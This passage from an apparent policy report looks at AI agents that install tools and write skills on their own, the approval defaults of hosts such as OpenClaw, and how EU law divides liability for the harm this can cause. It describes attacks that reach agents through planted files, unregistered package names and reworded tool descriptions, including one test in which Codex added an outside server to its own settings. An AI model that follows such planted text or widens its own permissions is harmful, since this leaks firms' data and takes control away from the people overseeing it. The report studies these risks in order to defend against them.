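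However an agent installs a tool, it may be relying on a stranger's suggestion. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of files that websites publish for AI systems to read, covering 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, about 2 per cent, a file pointed to a code package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that would contact their server when run, and the first contact came within an hour.

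### What current hosts allow without asking

OpenClaw's rules on skills that agents write have changed considerably within a few months. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, an agent that tried to put its own skill into use triggered an approval prompt by default. In a blog post that June, OpenClaw gave a good reason for reviewing skills first. A user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can affect all the work that follows.

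An unofficial guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, shows that the default had changed by October. The agent could now edit its skills after a conversation without asking, and it kept no earlier version to restore. The November version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* keeps the automatic edits but saves the previous version first, so the user can undo a change. A security scan can still block a skill. The user sees a notice in OpenClaw's control panel, but someone who talks to the agent through a messaging app gets one only if an administrator has turned on notices there.

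A firm that reviewed OpenClaw in May, kept the default settings and installed the updates would therefore now have an agent that writes its own skills without asking, even though nobody at the firm had decided to allow it.

OpenClaw also loosened its rules for changing settings. In August, a person had to approve any such change that an agent requested, and had to do so in the operator's control panel rather than by typing "yes" in the chat. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, agents with "Full Access", the default, could make permitted changes without a prompt. Agents with restricted permissions still needed a person's approval. Oddly, OpenClaw asks people to confirm the same kinds of change when they request them directly in its own chat.

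Installing a tool often takes only a command, so the rules for running commands matter too. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands run without approval unless someone tightens the settings. KiloClaw, a service built on OpenClaw, blocks every command by default until the user lists the permitted ones, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. Docker's agent software runs read-only tools without asking and asks before running anything else.

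Judging by Anthropic's documentation, an installation command in Claude Code's auto mode would presumably go through the same automatic checker as other tool calls. Even in its most permissive mode, Claude Code still prompts the user before a few actions, such as deleting critical folders. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, the company's coding agent, Vibe Code, loads a project's skills and settings only from folders the user trusts. This protects against unfamiliar folders, but perhaps not against a skill that an agent adds to a trusted one.

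In a test by Forever Security, a planted file led OpenAI's Codex to add an outside tool server to its own settings, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

All this documentation describes what the hosts permit. It doesn't report how often agents install tools in ordinary use or how often their owners notice.

### What the clerk agreed to

The clerk asked for a total in euros. She didn't choose the converter, its publisher or its version, and she may not know that the agent had to install anything. Arguably, she still agreed to the installation, since people who ask for a result normally accept the ordinary means of getting it. An agent that asked her about every step would save her little work.

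This is convincing when the means used for a task don't outlast it. If you ask an assistant to book a restaurant, you won't mind him making a phone call, but you probably would mind him taking out a two-year phone contract in your name. A tool server added to the host's settings is more like the contract, because it remains after the clerk has her total. It may also receive other people's data, and its publisher can change it later.

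Asking the clerk to approve the tool wouldn't fully solve this, because she can speak only for her own task. Her colleagues' invoices may also pass through the tool, and she has no authority to accept it for them, so the firm can still lack the approval it needs even if she answers the prompt with an honest "yes".

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to delegation. Ordinary permission systems assume that it's fairly clear who is giving authority and that the authority stays the same when passed on. With an agent, authority passes from the user through the model, its memory and its tools to the host, and its meaning can change at each step. The clerk's "total in euros" may reach the host as a request to install a server, with nothing in that request to link it to the clerk's words.

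They suggest thinking of an agent as a human delegate you only partly trust. The employer limits what the delegate can do and makes sure mistakes can be corrected. The comparison seems useful, though a human assistant would usually know that a phone contract needs a separate conversation with the employer.

Archiving unused skills doesn't solve the problem either. OpenClaw archives a self-written skill if nobody uses it for 30 days, but a converter that the agent uses every week will never be archived. The tools most likely to stay are therefore those that handle the most data.

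### Four rules for the missing converter

The simplest rule is that agents may not install anything. Under this rule, the office agent adds up the euro invoices, lists the other three separately and explains that it can't convert them. The clerk converts them in a few minutes, and the agent still has only the tools that the security team reviewed.

But the agent may convert currency without a tool, using an exchange rate from the model's training data. Suppose it uses 1.02 euros per franc when the day's rate is 1.07. It would convert an invoice for 12,000 francs to €12,240 instead of €12,840, leaving the clerk's total €600 short. The firm should also test what the agent does when it lacks a tool.

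A ban on agents installing tools also needs software to enforce it. In September, OpenClaw had a rule that agents must use its skill-writing tool and not change skill files directly, but it conceded that in ordinary sessions the rule was "advisory and prompt-enforced". To enforce a ban, a firm would have to deny the agent write access to the skill folders and settings, and restrict the commands it can run. An accounts agent can work under those conditions, but a coding agent mostly can't, because it may need new packages several times a day.

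Under a second rule, the agent proposes a tool and a person approves it. The office agent would name the converter, its publisher and version, and the data it would receive. An administrator would then decide whether to install it, for which agents and for how long. The clerk would have to wait for that decision, perhaps until the next day.

OpenClaw still offers something like this as an option. In its "propose" mode, an agent's background review saves a complete draft of a skill with a reason for it, and the draft has no effect until somebody applies it. The user can compare a changed skill with the old one in the control panel, or have the agent read all the drafts and recommend which to keep. The agent still asks before saving anything. But it's a poor judge of its own proposals, and a busy person may just follow its recommendation.

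OpenClaw also does not announce the drafts. Each agent can have up to 50 pending, and once it reaches that limit, background reviews save no new ones. A firm that chose this mode and never checked the list would unintentionally ban self-written skills, except those that users explicitly request.

OpenClaw's default of changing first and undoing later avoids the wait. It works reasonably well when a changed skill formats a report badly. But undoing a change restores only the skill. If a faulty converter led the agent to email wrong totals to suppliers for a week, the suppliers would still have those emails.

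A third rule lets the agent install only from a list approved beforehand. If the firm had approved one version of one converter, the office agent could install it immediately and the clerk would have her total within minutes. OpenClaw lets an operator enforce such a list with a program that runs before each installation and allows it, blocks it or gives a warning. If the program gives a warning and there's no way to ask a person, the installation stops.

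However, somebody has to anticipate which tools the agent will need. A firm that trades only in euros may not think to list a currency converter until its first Swiss invoice arrives. The list may also miss tools that the agent writes itself. OpenClaw lets firms set a list of permitted skills for each agent, but an agent can always see the skills it wrote, even if they aren't on the list. A firm that relies on the list would also have to turn off skill-writing.

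The fourth rule allows an agent to install a tool temporarily, with no more authority than the agent itself had. The office agent could add a converter for this one question and remove it afterwards. This limit still permits too much, because the office agent can read all the invoices and send emails, and the converter could be given the same access. The converter needs only three amounts and three currency codes, so the firm should give it nothing else.

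Hosts already apply part of this rule to sub-agents, which a main agent starts. In Claude Code, if the main agent runs in one of the more permissive modes, every sub-agent inherits that mode, and the developer can't set a stricter one for a particular sub-agent. Anthropic warns that a sub-agent may behave less carefully than the main agent. So a sub-agent has no more authority than its parent, but it may have far more than its job requires. In OpenClaw, an agent can require a sub-agent to run in a sandbox, and the sub-agent won't start without one.

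Temporary tools also have to be removed completely. OpenClaw closes some tool servers after ten idle minutes but leaves their entries in the settings, so the agent may be able to restart them later. Removing an entry won't retrieve data the server has already received. If the clerk asks the same question every month, carefully reviewing one permanent converter would be safer than having the agent choose and install one 12 times a year, perhaps a different version each time.

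| Rule | What the clerk gets | Who chooses the converter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No installation | A partial total at once | Nobody | The agent converts from memory |
| Agent proposes, person approves | A full total after a wait | The agent suggests, an administrator decides | The administrator approves without reading |
| Approved list only | A full total at once, if the list has a converter | The administrator, in advance | The agent writes its own tool instead |
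| Temporary, with limited authority | A full total at once | The agent | The tool or the data outlasts the task |

For the accounts department, the approved list seems best for needs the firm can foresee, with proposals for everything else. Temporary installation suits a tool that can do its calculation in a sandbox without contacting anyone. A programmer testing a dozen packages in a throwaway environment might reasonably use temporary installation as the first choice.

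### A second agent inherits the converter

Suppose the office agent finds a converter on ClawHub on Monday and installs it in OpenClaw's shared folder. The firm's purchasing agent, which compares suppliers' offers and places orders, runs on the same machine. When it starts a new session on Thursday, it finds the converter and uses it on a Japanese supplier's confidential offer.

| Step | What decided it | What a person had approved |
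|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for a total in euros | The clerk | The total |
| The office agent picks a converter | The agent's model | Nothing about this tool |
| The host allows the installation | Its settings | The settings in general, if anybody read them |
| The purchasing agent receives the converter | The location of the folder | The purchasing agent with its earlier tools |
| The purchasing agent converts the offer | The agent's model | The comparison of offers |

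None of the people involved approved the use of this converter on suppliers' offers. If the offer leaked, the clerk could truthfully say that she had only asked for a total. The purchasing manager could say that his agent had no converter when he approved it. The administrator had accepted a default setting months earlier.

Each of the four rules would break this chain at a different point. Under a ban, there would be no converter to inherit. A temporary converter would be gone by Thursday if the removal worked. With proposals or an approved list, the result would depend on whether the approval named the agents that could use the converter. If the administrator wrote only "currency converter: approved", the purchasing agent would get it too.

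In OpenClaw, an administrator can limit inheritance by giving the purchasing agent its own list of permitted skills. The agent can then use only the shared skills on that list. An agent without its own list gets the general default, or has no restriction if the firm hasn't set one. A skill that the office agent wrote for itself stays with that agent unless somebody copies it into a shared folder, so inheritance is mainly a problem with installed skills.

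If the purchasing agent has its own copy of the shared `currency-converter` skill in its workspace, it uses that copy instead of the shared one. An administrator who corrects the shared copy may therefore think both agents have the correction when only one does.

The limit on a tool's authority needs adjusting when the tool passes to another agent. The office agent can't place orders, but the purchasing agent can. If the converter took on the authority of whichever agent was using it, it would gain access to the ordering system just by being in a shared folder. A safer rule would give an inherited tool only the authority that both agents have, until a person has reviewed it for use by the second agent. This might leave the converter with very little authority, but it doesn't need much to do its job.

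To trace all this afterwards, the firm needs a record that stays with the tool. It should list the user whose task prompted the installation, the agent that chose the tool, the person or rule that allowed it, the exact version, the agents that may use it and the date the approval ends. Each agent also needs its own login so that the converter's log can show which one sent the Japanese offer.

OpenClaw records part of this for self-written skills, including who changed a skill, when and why. It keeps the newest 500 entries for each agent and the newest ten versions of each skill. At five changes a day, each entry would be kept for 100 days, so a firm that wanted to investigate an older mistake would have to save the entries elsewhere.

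Withdrawing an inherited tool is harder than installing it, because the firm has to find every agent that uses it and every copy. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, 37 of them preprints, and found the field weak on withdrawing capabilities and on day-to-day governance. The review included 11 papers on attacks and 12 on defences, but only three audits and two papers on operations. The case for limiting an inherited tool to the authority both agents share therefore rests more on reasoning than on tests, and a firm that adopts the rule should try it on a harmless tool first.

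## How duties are divided among developers, deployers, users and publishers

An agent that uses other companies' tools can cause harm that no single party brought about. Suppose the reworded description of `send_email` leads the office agent to attach an invoice that shows one vendor what another charges. The publisher wrote the new line, the host passed it to the model, the firm gave the agent access to the invoices, and a clerk asked for the email.

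### Control, knowledge, profit or the ability to pay

People who disagree about who should answer for the leak often disagree about what duties should be based on. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties among companies, builds on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Different principles of this kind would make different parties responsible for the leaked invoice.

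If duties follow control, they go to whoever could have prevented the harm. This is attractive because a duty achieves little if the party that has it can't prevent the harm. But the publisher, the host's maker and the firm could each have stopped the leak, so each might reasonably have left it to the others.

The parties know different things, too. The publisher knew about the new line, but only the firm knew that its invoices contained confidential prices. A rule based on what a party actually knew would also reward anyone who avoided looking. It is better to base the rule on what a party should have foreseen. The publisher of an email tool should foresee that some attachments are confidential, even if it can't know which.

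Assigning a duty to whoever profits would exempt a volunteer who gives a tool away. That seems fair, though free software can do as much damage as paid software. This rule also doesn't clearly identify one responsible party, because the firm profits from the agent too when its clerks save time.

The ability to pay matters most to the victim, who may recover very little from a company with two programmers. But a large company that has to pay for others' mistakes may refuse small publishers' tools.

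Schnurr wants to assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to manage the risk, which mostly means whoever has both control and knowledge. That seems right for preventing harm. Compensation can work differently, because a party able to pay can compensate the victim first and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with high-risk systems that pass through several hands. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

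- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, unless a contract divides the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer with the recruitment agent could take the second route by connecting a tool that scores applicants' facial expressions. The third route requires no technical change. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant and becomes the provider by using it to filter job applicants' CVs.

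A retailer with no engineers could therefore become responsible for the conformity assessment of an agent someone else built. Article 25(2) is meant to make this workable by requiring the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the July 2026 amendments, explains that the first provider stops being the provider but must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. For the recruitment agent, this might mean providing the original bias tests, a warning that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, and a test account.

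The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This protects the maker of an office assistant from customers who ignore its instructions, but it does not protect job applicants. If the retailer uses the assistant for recruitment anyway, the retailer becomes the provider and has no right to the documents it needs for a proper assessment. Schnurr adds that it is unclear what form the restriction must take, or whether the maker also needs technical safeguards.

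Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose AI models and to make breaches punishable. This was a position for negotiations with the member states, not the final law.

Article 25's duties are delayed along with the other high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* warns that the delay gives companies more time but doesn't materially reduce the work.

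### A written agreement with each supplier

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating a tool's publisher directly in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a tool, service, component, process or AI system used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

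Schnurr (2026) suggests in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that such agreements combine two ways of sharing information. The supplier should announce some things unprompted, such as an update that could affect risks, because the provider may not know to ask. The provider should also be able to request information, for example after an incident. If a publisher rewrote the tool that extracts text from CVs, it would tell the recruitment agent's provider. If older applicants then dropped off the shortlist, the provider could ask for the tool's logs.

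Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring the publisher to share only information that the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act. He suggests that the provider could ask for more information about tools that have a greater effect on the system's risks. The publisher of the CV tool might have to explain how it tests for errors, while a calendar tool would need only a short description.

Publishers also have trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive information and report the result to the provider. A registry that already builds packages from source code, as Docker does, might be a natural choice. But the Act does little to encourage registries to take on this work. Tool registries are in much the same position as platforms that host large numbers of AI models, which CERRE (2025) describes as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates",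 although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks.

Suppose the recruitment agent uses tools from eight publishers, each of which relies on five suppliers. If the provider needed an agreement with every company, it would have to sign 48 (8 + 8 × 5), including 40 with companies it may never have heard of. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the provider signs eight agreements and each publisher collects information from its own suppliers. This is far more practical, but Article 25(4) barely covers the agreements further up the chain, and the provider won't get the information if a publisher's supplier doesn't pass it on.

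An agreement is hardest to get when the agent finds a tool while it is working. Schnurr considers the requirement infeasible for services that an agent contacts only at run time, since the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The same problem would arise if the recruitment agent installed a tool it had just found in a registry. The provider of a high-risk agent therefore has a good reason to ban such installations, or to allow only tools from publishers that have already signed an agreement.

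Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted it. These limits would spare a weather service from paperwork about the use of its tool in recruitment. They would also give publishers a reason to avoid contracts that mention high-risk use, which could leave a provider with no right to information about the tools it most needs to understand.

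### The exemption for open-source tools

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models.

This matters a lot for tool servers because many are open source. The ToolHive registry accepts only open-source servers. If the recruitment agent's provider took all its tools from that registry, it might not be able to demand a written agreement from any of their publishers, though its own duties under the Act would be the same.

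For a tool that runs locally, the provider can make up for much of this by reading the code, testing it and keeping the version it tested. But having the code doesn't give the provider advance notice of the next release or a promise that somebody will fix a fault. The exemption still seems right for volunteers, because someone who writes a calendar tool at the weekend shouldn't have to negotiate with every recruitment company that downloads it.

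The open-source exemption is narrower than it looks. Schnurr points out that a web service may be free to use without being open source. Under recital 103 of the AI Act, components supplied for a price, or monetised through paid support or a platform, should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. A recital guides how courts read a law but isn't itself a rule. Even so, a company that gives away its server's code and sells a hosted version would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

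### What the parties don't have to tell each other

Suppose the retailer adds the facial-expression tool and becomes the new provider. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires the retailer to tell the first provider. The retailer must register the system in an EU database, but the first provider might learn of the change only when the retailer asks for documents or an applicant complains. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of risks and serious incidents, but adding a tool isn't necessarily a risk or a serious incident.

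The Act also leaves open whether first providers must watch for such changes themselves. Schnurr doubts that a company serving many customers through an online interface could monitor every use. Close monitoring could also intrude on applicants' privacy, since the first provider might have to examine their CVs to find out what the retailer was doing. Simply requiring the retailer to report new tools would be cheaper and more private.

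The same lack of information hampers investigations. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate serious incidents and report them to the authorities. According to Schnurr, suppliers have to help only as far as Article 25(4) requires, so the maintainer of an exempt open-source tool may have no duty to help. The provider must keep the logs it controls, but it usually doesn't control those on a publisher's server.

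Schnurr finds it unclear whether a provider that forbids high-risk use of its system must still help if somebody builds that system into a high-risk one as a component. Article 25(2) exempts such a provider from the duty to cooperate, but Article 25(4) contains no matching exception.

Duties are even harder to assign when an agent enters a high-risk area by itself, as in the earlier example of an assistant that rejects job applicants while clearing a shared inbox. Under Article 25, responsibility depends on which party changed the system's purpose. The developer made the agent able to send rejections, the firm gave it the inbox, and the user typed the request, but none of them decided to use it for recruitment. The firm seems the best party to hold responsible first because it can keep applications out of the agent's reach. But the developer could protect all its customers at once by having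 the agent stop and ask whenever it comes across an application.

### Duties without practical control

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act assumes stable systems and clearly separated roles, and that agents strain both assumptions. In their view, agents widen existing gaps in knowledge between the parties, and rules that rely on disclosure by providers don't adequately address responsibility spread across many parties.

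One of their examples is a vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. The agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The model's weaknesses, the way people set up the agent and its users' requests could all have contributed, which makes it hard to divide the blame. But a vending machine is probably not a high-risk system, so the example doesn't test the Act's rules for providers.

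In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that laws that misdescribe agents will shift liability from the parties that control the risk to parties that do not. In their main example, a deployer takes a freely available language model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. They conclude that the AI Act provides no clear framework for deciding who is liable for what the combined system does.

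The Act handles this example better than they acknowledge. A company that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name is that system's provider. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, and each has its own provider. In the example, the company responsible for the agent is the one with control, since it chose the database and the agent's permissions.

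Osmond and Jego also weaken their case by arguing that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to its developer. Later, criticising the UK's data protection regulator, they argue that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose, and that excessive access to data is a failure by the developer. Together, these passages suggest that a developer can foresee the kinds of harm an agent might do, even without predicting each step.

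The criticism is much more convincing when a publisher changes a remote tool later. The recruitment agent's provider has to keep the agent accurate and secure, but it can't see or prevent new code on the publisher's server. It can disconnect the tool, but only if it finds out about the change. A written agreement might help if the publisher is honest, but a dishonest publisher wouldn't report the change.

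Article 25 can also make a party responsible for more than it controls. A retailer that adds a facial-expression tool should answer for that decision, but it also becomes the provider of the whole modified agent, including parts it did not change. The first provider's duty to cooperate only partly solves this problem.

### Users

Users have hardly any duties of their own. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. At work, the employer is the deployer, and employees mainly have to follow its instructions.

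The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened the Act's rule on AI literacy, but providers and deployers, including the firm, must still take measures to support the knowledge of staff who work with AI systems. The duty covers ordinary office agents too. The firm could use training to show clerks what a changed tool might look like, but training can't help if the host hides the change.

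According to A&O Shearman, consumer organisations can now bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of publishers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers many publishers that the AI Act does not, because it applies to most digital products, whether or not they are used for a high-risk purpose. From 11 December 2027, a company that places such a product on the EU market must assess its security risks, keep an inventory of its software components and check third-party components, including open-source ones. During a support period of normally at least five years, the company must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, with an exception for some custom-made products.

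One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users, so a firm with a compromised local tool server should hear about it from the publisher.

The Act requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that add functions. The invoice publisher would have to let customers install a security fix without also taking `pay_invoice`. The Act also favours automatic security updates as the default where they suit the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. A firm can therefore keep pinning its tools, provided somebody reads the notices and installs the fixes promptly.

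The Act generally doesn't cover software that customers only reach remotely. It does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that an installed product needs for one of its functions. If the invoice publisher supplies a small program that sends invoices to its own server for reading, the publisher's duties probably extend to that server. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities.

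A&O Shearman notes that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Neither law requires a publisher to announce every new sentence in a tool's description, though such a sentence may change what an agent does.

### Who pays after a harmful update

The new Product Liability Directive sets the rules for who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. Software, including AI systems and software that runs only in the cloud, counts as a product. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

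A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A publisher that can still change its tool therefore stays responsible for what its changes do. If the publisher supplies a safety fix and the owner doesn't install it, the publisher may escape liability, so people who pin their tools to a fixed version take on some of the risk.

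Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer unless they prove that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. This rule is sensible and treats modifiers more leniently than the AI Act does.

Suppose a private user has an agent with a tool for sorting files, and a faulty update deletes her family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, so she could claim the cost of recovering them from the tool's publisher. If the tool came with the agent, she could instead claim the full amount from the agent's developer. The developer could then try to recover the money from the publisher, unless the publisher was a small company and the developer had agreed by contract not to.

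Her position is worse if she added the tool herself. Under recital 18 of the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to another company's component just by making the connection technically possible. A developer whose agent accepts any MCP server could argue that the tool was outside its control. If the tool was also open-source software that a volunteer published outside any business, she might have nobody to claim from, because the directive wouldn't apply to the volunteer either.

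The directive would not help the vendor whose prices the office agent leaked. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Its recitals exclude purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination, so an applicant treated unfairly by the recruitment agent would have to rely on other laws.

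### What the contracts leave to the firm

The vendor would probably seek compensation from the firm that sent the invoice, especially if the firm had promised to keep the vendor's prices confidential. The firm could then try to recover its loss from the publisher, but whether it could do so would depend largely on their contract.

Hosts and registries generally leave the risk of third-party tools with whoever installs them. OpenAI expects organisations to check custom servers themselves, and the official MCP registry, Docker and ClawHub don't guarantee the tools they list. Nothing in their published guidance suggests they expect to pay for harm caused by a bad tool, though a court would look at the full contract and local law.

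Docker builds and signs many of its servers itself, so if duties followed control, it would accept more risk than the MCP registry. It doesn't, which is understandable, because a company that promised to pay for every fault it missed might check fewer servers or stop offering small publishers' tools.

Limits on damages matter as much as the promises. Suppose the email tool costs €20 a month and the publisher limits its liability to 12 months' fees, or €240. If the firm owes the vendor €15,000, it could recover at most €240 from the publisher and would bear the other €14,760. The publisher might reasonably reply that it can't insure a customer's trade secrets for €20 a month.

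A firm with some bargaining power could ask for terms that prevent the loss, such as requiring the publisher to give 14 days' notice before it rewords a description, keep the old version available for a month and report any change of owner. These terms would take an honest publisher little work, since it could send the same notice to all its customers. A company with ten employees can't negotiate them with a large software supplier, but it can prefer publishers whose standard terms include them.

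Data protection law already requires such a notice. Nannini and colleagues list the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the laws that apply to accounting agents handling employees' or vendors' data. Under the GDPR, a publisher that processes such data on the firm's behalf must have a contract that binds it to the firm's documented instructions. If the firm has given general permission for subcontractors, the publisher must tell the firm before adding one, so that the firm can object. A publisher that secretly kept invoices with personal data for its own use would break these rules. But the GDPR doesn't protect a company's prices as such, and its notice rule for subcontractors doesn't cover a new sentence in a tool's description.

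### The office agent after its email tool changes

The table assumes that the office agent isn't high-risk, that its developer also makes the host, and that a registry lists the email server.

| Party | What it could see | What it could stop | What law or contract requires of it | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new description, if the host reports it | The new text reaching the model, by having the host hold back changes | Support for its staff's AI literacy; security duties for installed software from December 2027 | Asking for fresh approval when a description changes |
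| Deployer | The old and new descriptions, if the host keeps both; the emails already sent | The attachments, the recipients or the whole tool | Support for its staff's AI literacy; GDPR duties for personal data; any promise of confidentiality to its vendors | Reading tool changes, unless the firm gives somebody the job |
| User | The email and its attachment, if the host shows them | That one email, if the host asks first | Her employer's instructions | Noticing a change that the prompt does not show |
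| Publisher | Its new wording and the emails that pass through its server | The change itself, by withholding it or restoring the old text | Its contract with the firm; GDPR duties for personal data; security duties for any software it supplies for installation | Warning customers before it rewords a description |
| Registry | The listing, and the live description if it checks | New installations, by removing the listing | Its own published policy | Warning firms that have already connected |
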